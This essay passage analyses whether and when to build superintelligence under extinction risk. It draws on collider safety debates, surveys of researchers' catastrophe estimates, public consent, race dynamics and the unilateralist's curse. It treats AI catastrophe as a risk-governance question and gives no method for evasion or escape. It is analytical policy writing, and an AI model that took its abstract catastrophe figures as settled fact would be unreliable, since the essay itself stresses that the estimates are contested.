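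Without a threshold, people can easily keep putting off a launch as well as rush one. Bostrom compares repeated delay to a swimmer who has decided to go in but finds the water too cold each time they reach the edge. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each new group may sensibly prefer to wait a few more decades, and the launch never happens. Competition makes endless delay unlikely today. The danger would be greater under a worldwide agreement, which is also the arrangement most able to provide the 38 years that humanity's survival called for in the first example.

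## Whether the probabilities can be trusted

A break-even risk is useful only to someone who can tell whether the actual risk is above or below it. In Jones's first model, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best choice from running the AI for 40 years to stopping at once, and nobody can measure the risk that precisely. In a public dispute in 1999 over a much smaller extinction risk, physicists disagreed mainly about what such a number means.

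### The strangelet scare

Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that the collisions would create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to matter, the collider would have to produce one, and it would need a negative electric charge. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in whatever it landed in. A negative one would attract and absorb nuclei, and might grow until it turned the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius. The reviewers considered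 each condition unlikely.

They also pointed out that cosmic rays, which include fast heavy nuclei, have struck the Moon for billions of years without converting it into strange matter. But Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in this argument. A head-on collision between two beams could leave a strangelet almost at rest, whereas one produced by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and almost certainly break up before it stopped.

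They therefore considered the rarer head-on collisions between two cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars and eventually destroy those stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet must be below about one in 10¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would make 20 billion collisions a year, which puts the risk below two in a billion a year, or 1 in 50 million over its planned ten years.

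Dar and colleagues' limit on the risk does not support their conclusion that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were at that limit, running RHIC for that long would produce one fatal strangelet on average and have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

### An expected toll of 120

The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out this mistake in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which he first circulated in 2000. His main objection was to the limit itself. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion people is an expected toll of 120 deaths. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public, perhaps through radiation, and he guessed that most people would accept about ten deaths at most. A risk-averse society must regard a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as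 the same expected number of certain deaths, so it should reject a risk at the limit too.

De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. The Brookhaven reviewers took the criticism more seriously. They removed their original remark that even a limit of about 1 in 10,000, based on the Moon's survival, left "a comfortable margin of error", and said they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. Under their most pessimistic assumptions, their revised calculations still gave a limit of only 1 in 100,000, or up to 60,000 expected deaths.

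Kent stressed that these figures are limits, not estimates. The supernova evidence is just as compatible with zero risk, and the reviewers relied mainly on theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets could not form. Someone who was 99.9% confident in those reasons, and applied the supernova limit to the remaining 0.1%, would expect at most 0.12 deaths. However, the two arguments share some assumptions about physics. Jaffe and colleagues also acknowledge that the supernova limit could fail if strangelets decayed after a fraction of a second. Those made in space would then vanish before reaching a star, while one made at RHIC might still do damage.

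Kent derived a stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which cap the risk of killing about five people at one in a million a year. For the same expected number of deaths, the limit on the risk of killing everyone is about one in 10¹⁵ a year. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years at its present size, extinction would mean the loss of ten million times as many lives, and the limit falls to one in 10²². The supernova limit is about two million times higher than the limit of one in 10¹⁵.

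An obvious objection is that this standard counts an experiment's harms and ignores its benefits. Kent answered that the comparison with 120 certain deaths already allows for the benefits, since people would refuse to accept those deaths even for everything RHIC might discover. But he agreed that basic research might lead to something that saved many lives, which could justify a risk above one in 10¹⁵. Brookhaven would then have to argue that the discoveries were worth the danger, whereas it had told the public that the danger was negligible.

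The concession matters more than he suggests. If RHIC had a one in a million chance of leading to a discovery that saved ten million lives, the expected benefit would be ten lives. Counting only people then alive, that would justify a risk of 1 in 600 million, far more than his standard allows. His argument about the 120 deaths still holds, but the stricter limits are justified only for experiments with almost no expected benefit in lives.

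Kent also considered the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. He replied that nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year on the grounds that far more die naturally. His objection is compatible with counting the background hazard in a decision about AI, because advanced AI might remove other dangers, while a collider does not reduce the risk from asteroids.

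### When the calculation itself is wrong

A limit of one in 10¹⁵ is also far beyond what any single argument can establish. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a safety report gives the chance of disaster only on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(sound) × (stated risk) + P(flawed) × (risk if flawed)

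Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that reports of this quality have a serious flaw one time in 1,000, and that the chance of disaster if this one is flawed is 1 in 10,000. Then

P(disaster) = 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁷

or about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure. With 6.5 billion people alive, the expected toll rises from about 6 to about 650. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the stated risk smaller hardly helps. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the larger machine near Geneva. With the same chance of a flaw, that figure also gives one in ten million.

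A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Dar's supernova argument takes about 30 steps, and even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake. Experts have also made errors when they knew the stakes were high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. They had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout fatally poisoned a Japanese fisherman.

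The weak point is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. A faulty argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, RHIC had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom showed that its safety case had not allowed for the fact that only survivors can look back. Their corrected limit was one in 10¹² a year, lower than the original. For the LHC, Ord and his co-authors suppose that people would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. To stay within that limit, the chance of disaster if it is flawed would still have to be below 0.15%. They reasonably say that such a low figure needs an argument, but they don't argue that the true figure is higher.

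Making the same calculation more precise does little to solve this problem, but adding independent arguments does more. The LHC's safety case includes three arguments: any black holes would evaporate, any that did not evaporate would keep an electric charge, and stable, neutral black holes dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed certain dense stars. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. The true chance is probably higher because the arguments rely on some of the same physics.

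Some critics complained that this reasoning would forbid people to drop a pencil, because nobody can prove that it is perfectly safe. The authors answered that there is no known way for a pencil to destroy the world, so holding it seems just as dangerous as dropping it. They also applied the method to their own paper, using an example in which they put the risk of disaster at 1 in 1,000 if the argument behind an estimate is flawed. Even if the paper had a 90% chance of being wrong, the remaining 10% would raise a stated risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million in that example.

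The same correction lowers a high estimate. If an argument implies a 99.9% chance of catastrophe, but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10% if it were flawed, the overall figure is about 82%. Moderate estimates change little. If a risk of 10% comes from an argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, it stays close to 10%. For AI, however, there is no accepted calculation to correct.

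### What AI researchers estimate

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading journals and conferences, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18%.

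Estimates of the probability of doom vary widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, with some answers as high as 100%. Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists, although the people listed did not all mean the same thing by "doom".

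Other methods give different results:

| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median about 3% for AI experts, 0.4% for superforecasters |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or disempowerment if AI development is unimpeded | Median about 50% |
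| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | An AI catastrophe this century | More than four in ten said at least 10% |

The Harvard figure, from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), mostly shows how much estimates depend on who is asked, since the respondents had chosen to attend a talk about the danger. The October poll reported in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* roughly agrees with the larger survey, in which 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

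IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a more structured exercise. In late 2025, a panel of 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk anonymously, read each other's reasoning and revised their answers over three rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But an event could count as a catastrophe if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy, so the result is weak evidence about the likelihood of extinction.

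None of these samples is representative. Only a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and the sample probably includes too few researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less. Their staff can be more worried. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also finds that many skilled AI researchers know little about the central ideas in AI safety, so their expertise in AI doesn't make them experts on its dangers.

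The wording of questions also affects the answers. In the 2024 survey, the median forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The difference between the definitions seems too small to justify a 56-year gap. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly criticizes how the previous survey framed its question on extinction.

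### Forecasting records

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a thousand days can check whether it rained on about a hundred of them. Nobody can check an extinction forecast this way. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to compare forecasts. If humanity survives to 2100, a person who gave a 1% chance of extinction by then will have given survival a 99% chance, and one who said 25% will have given it 75%. Survival would therefore favour the first forecaster by a factor of only about 1.3.

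Forecasters' records on nearer-term questions help somewhat in judging whether to trust their probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an AI system about a 2% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it about 9%. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025. The AI Impacts surveys show the same tendency to expect progress too late. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one.

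These errors are a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than forecasters have said, but not necessarily to think it more dangerous. They do weaken low estimates that assume powerful AI is far away. The tournament's organisers later found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on settled questions, so their records do not show whose view of extinction to trust. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, says "nobody knows how to estimate it" but considers 10% within a decade reasonable, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

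The surveys also measure the wrong quantity for deciding whether to build superintelligence. Respondents estimate the overall chance of catastrophe, which includes futures where governments ban the technology or nobody manages to build it. The break-even formula needs the chance of catastrophe if people go ahead. For example, suppose someone gives a 10% overall chance of AI catastrophe and a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives this century, and thinks any such catastrophe would come from superintelligence. Their estimate of the risk if it is built should then be 20%. Refusing to build because of a high survey estimate could still be right, but building because of a low one would be a mistake if it is low because respondents expect restraint.

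### Choosing when the estimates disagree

One could conclude that such numbers are worthless. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that risk managers commonly have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, and cannot avoid them when doing nothing is itself one of the options. The table applies four break-even risks from earlier sections to the quartiles of the 2024 survey, treating them as the risk of going ahead:

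| Break-even risk | If the risk is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% (only existing people count, and so does every year of life) | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| 21% (the same, with a 1%-risk alternative worth 80% as much as success) | Gamble | Gamble | Refuse |
| 7.1% (unlimited wealth, with a curvature in consumption of 2) | Gamble | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1 in 900,000 (future generations count) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

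People with very different estimates can agree on whether to take the risk in the first and last rows. In the middle rows, the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even risk, so the expected-utility answer depends on which estimate one uses.

**Averaging** is the simplest way to choose one. If each of the three estimates is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is their mean, 12%. A person who maximises expected utility then gambles if the break-even risk is 21% and refuses if it is 7.1%. The argument-error formula similarly averages the probability of catastrophe if a calculation is sound and the probability if it is not.

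But some forecasters prefer to average estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds, because evidence that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor then multiplies the average by that factor too. For these estimates, the geometric mean gives 6.7%, just below 7.1%, so the answer in the third row changes from refusing to gambling. Adding more experts doesn't settle the matter, because they may share the same mistake if they have all read the same arguments, and someone still has to decide whether the Harvard audience or the superforecasters belong in the average.

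**Rules for ambiguity** keep the whole range of probabilities. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even if they can choose which colour wins. One rule that allows for this preference is to rank each option by its lowest expected utility across all the probabilities considered plausible. Unlike maximin, which depends only on the worst outcome, this rule also depends on how likely that outcome could be. If the survey's quartiles set the plausible range, the rule evaluates the gamble at a 25% risk, so it permits the gamble in the first row and rejects it in the second, where averaging would accept it.

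The rule gives great power to whoever is most pessimistic. If the range includes Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9%, the rule forbids the gamble even at a break-even risk of 97%, however many people disagree with him. Leaving him out means judging which estimates are plausible, which is much like deciding how much weight to give him in an average. The rule can also favour gambling. Suppose people care only about humanity's survival, and the total risk of extinction is 10% to 25% if they gamble and 2% to 30% if they refuse. Under the rule, they should gamble because 25% is lower than 30%, even though the midpoint of the range is lower for refusing.

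**Learning the true risk first** would be worth nothing in the first or last row, because the decision would be the same under all three estimates. In the second row, success is worth 35 and the alternative about 27.7. Gambling at the average risk of 12% has an expected utility of 30.8. If people could learn the true risk first, they would switch to the alternative if the risk was 25%, which would raise the expected utility by 1.6%, to about 31.3. About 0.8% of people die each year, so existing people should be willing to wait roughly two years to learn the true risk.

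For a collider, this kind of information is fairly easy to get. Kent thought that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have greatly lowered the upper limits on RHIC's risk. He wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part, and people to agree on an acceptable risk beforehand. Ord and his co-authors suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show a danger, and that the two take turns criticising each other's work.

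Months of argument in the 2022 tournament barely narrowed the gap between superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of the risk from AI, and another survey would mostly collect the same opinions. Tests on real systems could do more to establish which estimates are more accurate, but only if people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 25% predict different test results. If they agree about every test and disagree only about what a much more capable system would do, we can't learn from the tests who is right before someone builds such a system.

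## Who may take the risk for everyone

If no test can show how dangerous a superintelligence would be before somebody builds one, whoever decides whether to build it must do so without knowing the danger. A few companies now make that decision, and about eight billion people would die if they wrongly decided to build one.

### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to open, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would decline.

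Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. In Altman's case, nobody knew the probability of catastrophe, and the possible benefits and harms were both far larger. Altman had also asked almost none of the people he might be endangering, whereas the driver asked his passengers first. He thinks each difference gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

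The taxi comparison fits releasing a chatbot better than building a superintelligence that could cure ageing. For a passenger with 40 years to live, saving five minutes is worth about a 1 in 4 million risk of death, so a 1% risk is absurd. If one relative were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, a 1% risk might be reasonable, but the driver would still have to ask the others.

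Häggström does not say what risk he would accept. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls a lot for a single product. But he won't condemn a release on that calculation alone, because philosophers dispute how to treat tiny chances of enormous losses. He reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, a limit Aaronson calls his "Faust parameter".

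Such a limit has to cover all releases combined. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk of human extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2%, each of the 35 could carry only about 0.06%. Even if everyone agreed on that total, someone would still have to divide it among competing companies.

### An operation on everyone at once

In Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, the patient chooses for himself. Bostrom says the choice depends on factors such as the patient's tolerance for risk, how much he discounts future years, and whether a more skilful surgeon may become available. Patients can decide differently, and one patient's refusal doesn't stop another from having the operation. A superintelligence would affect everyone at once, so people couldn't each make the choice for themselves.

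Medical consent is hard to extend to a risk that everyone would face. If every person had a veto, Häggström points out, no project that affects many people could go ahead. If not everyone had one, some people would face the risk without being able to opt out, and the ethicist Sven Ove Hansson argues that this should not be called informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population".

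One reply is that refusing to launch also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to them. Suppose a launch now has a 10% risk of killing everyone, a year's work would cut that to 9%, and success would end death from disease and ageing. Launching now means 800 million expected deaths among people alive today. Waiting a year means about 776 million, including the 62 million who die during that year. Waiting is slightly better here, but many of the people who die during that year would have preferred the launch.

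This is a good reply to giving everyone a veto, since no option has everyone's consent. But it doesn't show that a company may choose for everyone. If people would die under either option, those whose lives are at stake have a claim to choose between the two.

The two kinds of death may also differ morally. A dying patient has no general right to make healthy neighbours risk their lives for his cure, so they can refuse without wronging him. But a ban goes further than refusing to help, because it stops other people from developing the cure. The patient and the neighbours can therefore both complain that someone else is making a life-or-death decision for them.

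A majority vote would settle who decides, but it would not protect everyone. Old people can gain from taking a risk that is bad for the young, so a mostly old electorate could force it on everyone else. Children and future generations could not vote. Requiring a two-thirds majority would protect more of the people who object, but it would let just over a third of voters delay a cure for everyone else.

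A vote would at least give developers a reason to share the benefits, since people who expected to gain nothing would probably vote against any risk.

### What the public has been asked

Polls, mostly from the United States, give some idea of whether a majority would agree. *My hobby running deranged surveys* reports informal online polls by an unnamed pollster, each of roughly 200 to 500 Americans. One asked whether people would choose "to live forever in perfect health and youth", with the option of changing their minds. Of those who answered, 66% said yes and 14% said no. But only 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75% thought it was a bad one.

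Many people therefore want the benefit but oppose the technology that might provide it. They may think the risk is too high, doubt that superintelligence would lead to longer lives, or oppose it for other reasons. Support also depended on the wording of the question. It rose from 6% to 12% when the question was about AI that improves itself, even though such AI might well become superintelligent.

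Larger polls have asked mainly about the danger:

- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues.
- Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of adults see at least a 61% chance of "significant harm to humanity" if people develop advanced AI without proper safeguards. The institute campaigns for limits on AI. For this survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected 2,000 online interviews, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.
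- Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* covers a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025. In that poll, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

The last result is hard to reconcile with the institute's survey from the same month, in which 49% expected superhuman AI within five years. Many people probably have no settled view, so their answers depend on how the question describes AI.

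*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2024) found, across five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, that people think preventing extinction deserves far more resources. But *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, found that most did not consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. This suggests that many people give less weight to future generations than maxipok does.

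None of these polls asked what chance of extinction people would accept in return for a large benefit. Surveys usually treat the two separately. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for example, asked how likely AI is to cause extinction in the next decade or two, then whether society should speed up AI progress, keep its current pace, slow it or pause it. Someone who answers "10%" and "slow it" might accept a 5% risk or no risk at all. To find out, a pollster would have to describe the benefit, say what would happen without it, and ask for the highest acceptable risk.

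The evidence therefore doesn't establish the public's break-even risk, but it suggests that Häggström's majority doesn't exist in the United States today and that few voters treat the question as a priority. But the United States has only about 4% of the world's people, and poorer or older populations might answer differently.

### Actors with more to fear

A government that decides alone may have a reason to launch earlier than would be best for humanity. It could lose a war or fall to a rival in ways that most of humanity would survive, so its yearly hazard is higher than humanity's. If a successful launch would end all these dangers, then under the stopping rule for survival described earlier, the government should launch at a higher risk than humanity should.

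Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Humanity's background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, but the government faces a 1% yearly chance of destruction:

| | Best date for humanity's survival | Best date for the government's survival |
|---|---|---|
| Launch after | 38 years | 17 years |
| Risk at launch | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| Humanity's total chance of extinction | 4.6% | 10.2% |

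A government can be careful and well informed, use the same estimates as everyone else, and still count dangers that matter more to it than to others.

Better safety methods can then raise the chance of extinction. Suppose the launch risk is now 20%, so the government is still waiting. Within five years, an international agreement will govern the decision and delay the launch until the best date for humanity, which makes the total chance of extinction about 3.8%. If researchers publish a method that cuts the launch risk to 8%, the government will launch at once, before the agreement takes effect, and the chance of extinction will more than double.

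If the agreement were already in force, the same method would reduce the total risk from 3.8% to 2.9%. The method would also help if no agreement were coming, because the government would otherwise wait eight years and launch at a risk of 8.7%. So the method does harm only if it leads someone to act before a more cautious decision-maker can take over.

*Notes on risk compensation* describes a related effect that needs only one developer. Drivers may go faster in safer cars, and an AI developer may release a more powerful system because new safety methods make it less dangerous. Suppose the developer's utility is 1 if it survives without AI and 1 + C if it survives with a system of capability C. With safety work S, its chance of survival is e^(−C/S). This formula fits the assumptions of the model and gives these results:

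| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen if benefits are unlimited | Chance of survival | Capability chosen if it cannot usefully exceed 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

When the system is very dangerous, the developer doesn't use it, so nobody dies. Some safety work makes it worth using while it is still risky, so the chance of survival falls. If the benefits have a limit, further safety work eventually raises that chance again. Aviation followed this pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Later improvements, however, made each flight much safer.

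Taking more risk as a system becomes safer can be reasonable. If the developer's utilities matched everyone else's, the extra benefits would be worth the danger. Other people have grounds to object when the developer gets most of the benefit or cares less than they do about extinction.

### The unilateralist's curse

Separate actors can take too many risks even when they all want what is best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can act without the others' agreement. If the members judge the action independently, the most optimistic member's judgment determines whether it is taken.

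The same thing happens at auctions. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since all the other bidders valued the item less. In 1859, many landowners could have released rabbits in Australia, and it took only one to do it. Thomas Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

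If each of N actors has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be beneficial, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the action's true value is −1, and each actor's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a 16% chance of mistakenly acting. The chance that at least one acts is 29% with two actors, 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten. So even if each of five careful AI companies would probably reject a system, it could still be more likely than not that one of them launches it.

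Sharing evidence may resolve the disagreement. If it doesn't, the actors can hold a vote and accept the result. With five actors, the chance that a majority makes the same mistake is only 3%. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 similarly left the decision to a joint meeting.

An actor who cannot consult the others can still require a larger margin of benefit before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if true values vary about as much as the errors in estimating them, each of four actors should act only when they estimate the action's value at above 1, rather than above 0. This reduces the chance that somebody takes the harmful action from 50% to 9%, while an action with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore argues that the curse is not a flaw that affects all agents, because rational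 ones can allow for it.

The calculations assume that errors are independent, but AI companies read the same research and hire from the same small group of people, so they may all overlook the same danger. The number of companies then matters less, but voting among them doesn't help much either. Letting more people vote might help, and Bostrom and his co-authors consider including everyone the action would affect. They also point out that a vote among those able to act could be biased, because people who thought the technology too dangerous may never have learned to build it.

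The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. If five actors each have a veto, a beneficial action with a true value of +1 has a 58% chance of being blocked by mistake. With eight billion vetoes, almost nothing would go ahead. This is another reason to prefer a majority vote to universal consent.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much important progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. For example, most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going.

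The historical record of dissidents gives little support to acting alone when the risk is human extinction. Past societies could often copy the dissidents who were right and recover from the mistakes of those who were wrong. Humanity could not recover from extinction, and the record contains no examples of it because only survivors could write one.

### "Someone else will do it"

Developers often say that if they stopped, someone less careful would build the technology anyway. Suppose a company puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it launches now, 30% if its rival does, and 2% if both wait for better safety methods. Once the first launch succeeds, nobody else needs to launch.

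If the rival is certain to go ahead, launching first reduces the risk from 30% to 20%. But if the company waits and the rival launches with probability x, the risk is

x × 30% + (1 − x) × 2%

The risk from waiting is above 20% only if x is more than about 64%. If there is an even chance that the rival would also wait, the risk is 16%, and the company should wait.

The argument is sound if the company really is safer, the rival is likely enough to launch whatever the company does, nobody can stop the rival in some other way, and a successful launch by the company removes the danger from the rival. If the rival still launches afterwards, the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%, which is worse than staying out and letting the rival launch alone.

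The company's own preparations can help start the race that it gives as its reason to launch. Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of launching if the company holds back. Waiting then carries a risk of 13.2%, which is lower than the risk of launching. But if the company builds a system in case it needs one, the rival may become alarmed and 80% likely to launch. Waiting would then carry a risk of 24.4%, and launching first would be safer.

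Two companies that care only about avoiding catastrophe would both prefer to wait, provided each trusts the other to wait. They need a way to check on each other more than punishments. Häggström instead compares the "someone else will" argument, combined with commercial incentives, to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

For the comparison to hold, the companies must also want to win. Suppose a company values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and catastrophe at 0. If both wait, each is equally likely to launch first later:

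| | The rival waits | The rival tries to launch now |
|---|---|---|
| The company waits | 0.735 | 0.35 |
| The company tries to launch now | 0.80 | 0.575 |

The company does better by trying to launch early, whatever the rival does. If the rival reasons the same way, each gets 0.575, although both could have had 0.735 by waiting. A legal penalty of 0.1 for launching early would reduce the value of launching while the rival waits from 0.80 to 0.70, so waiting would be better as long as the rival waited too. The penalty would not be enough if the company expected its rival to break the law.

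Races between countries can work the same way. The United States and China are speeding up AI investment while acknowledging that it could lead to catastrophe, even though the standard economic theory of options predicts that decision-makers will delay investments with very uncertain results. Tan's *The Suicide Region* explains this with a model in which each side tries to act before the other.

Each of the leading AI companies can easily think it is the safer one, as their history shows. According to Häggström, the founders of DeepMind wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. If each of the four thinks its own launch would be less dangerous than any other company's, at least three of them are wrong.

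The argument from competition also shaped Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that if a company without a lead paused, others would build the most advanced models instead. But if every company followed this rule, none would pause in a close race, even if they all thought the next model was too dangerous.

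In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier," Amodei called for companies to coordinate the pace of AI progress and for governments to cooperate globally. He also committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators inside the company without waiting for its rivals, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Altman's response is some evidence that a company can influence a rival by acting first. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up a lead, so Altman's pledge doesn't show that OpenAI would join a pause lasting years.
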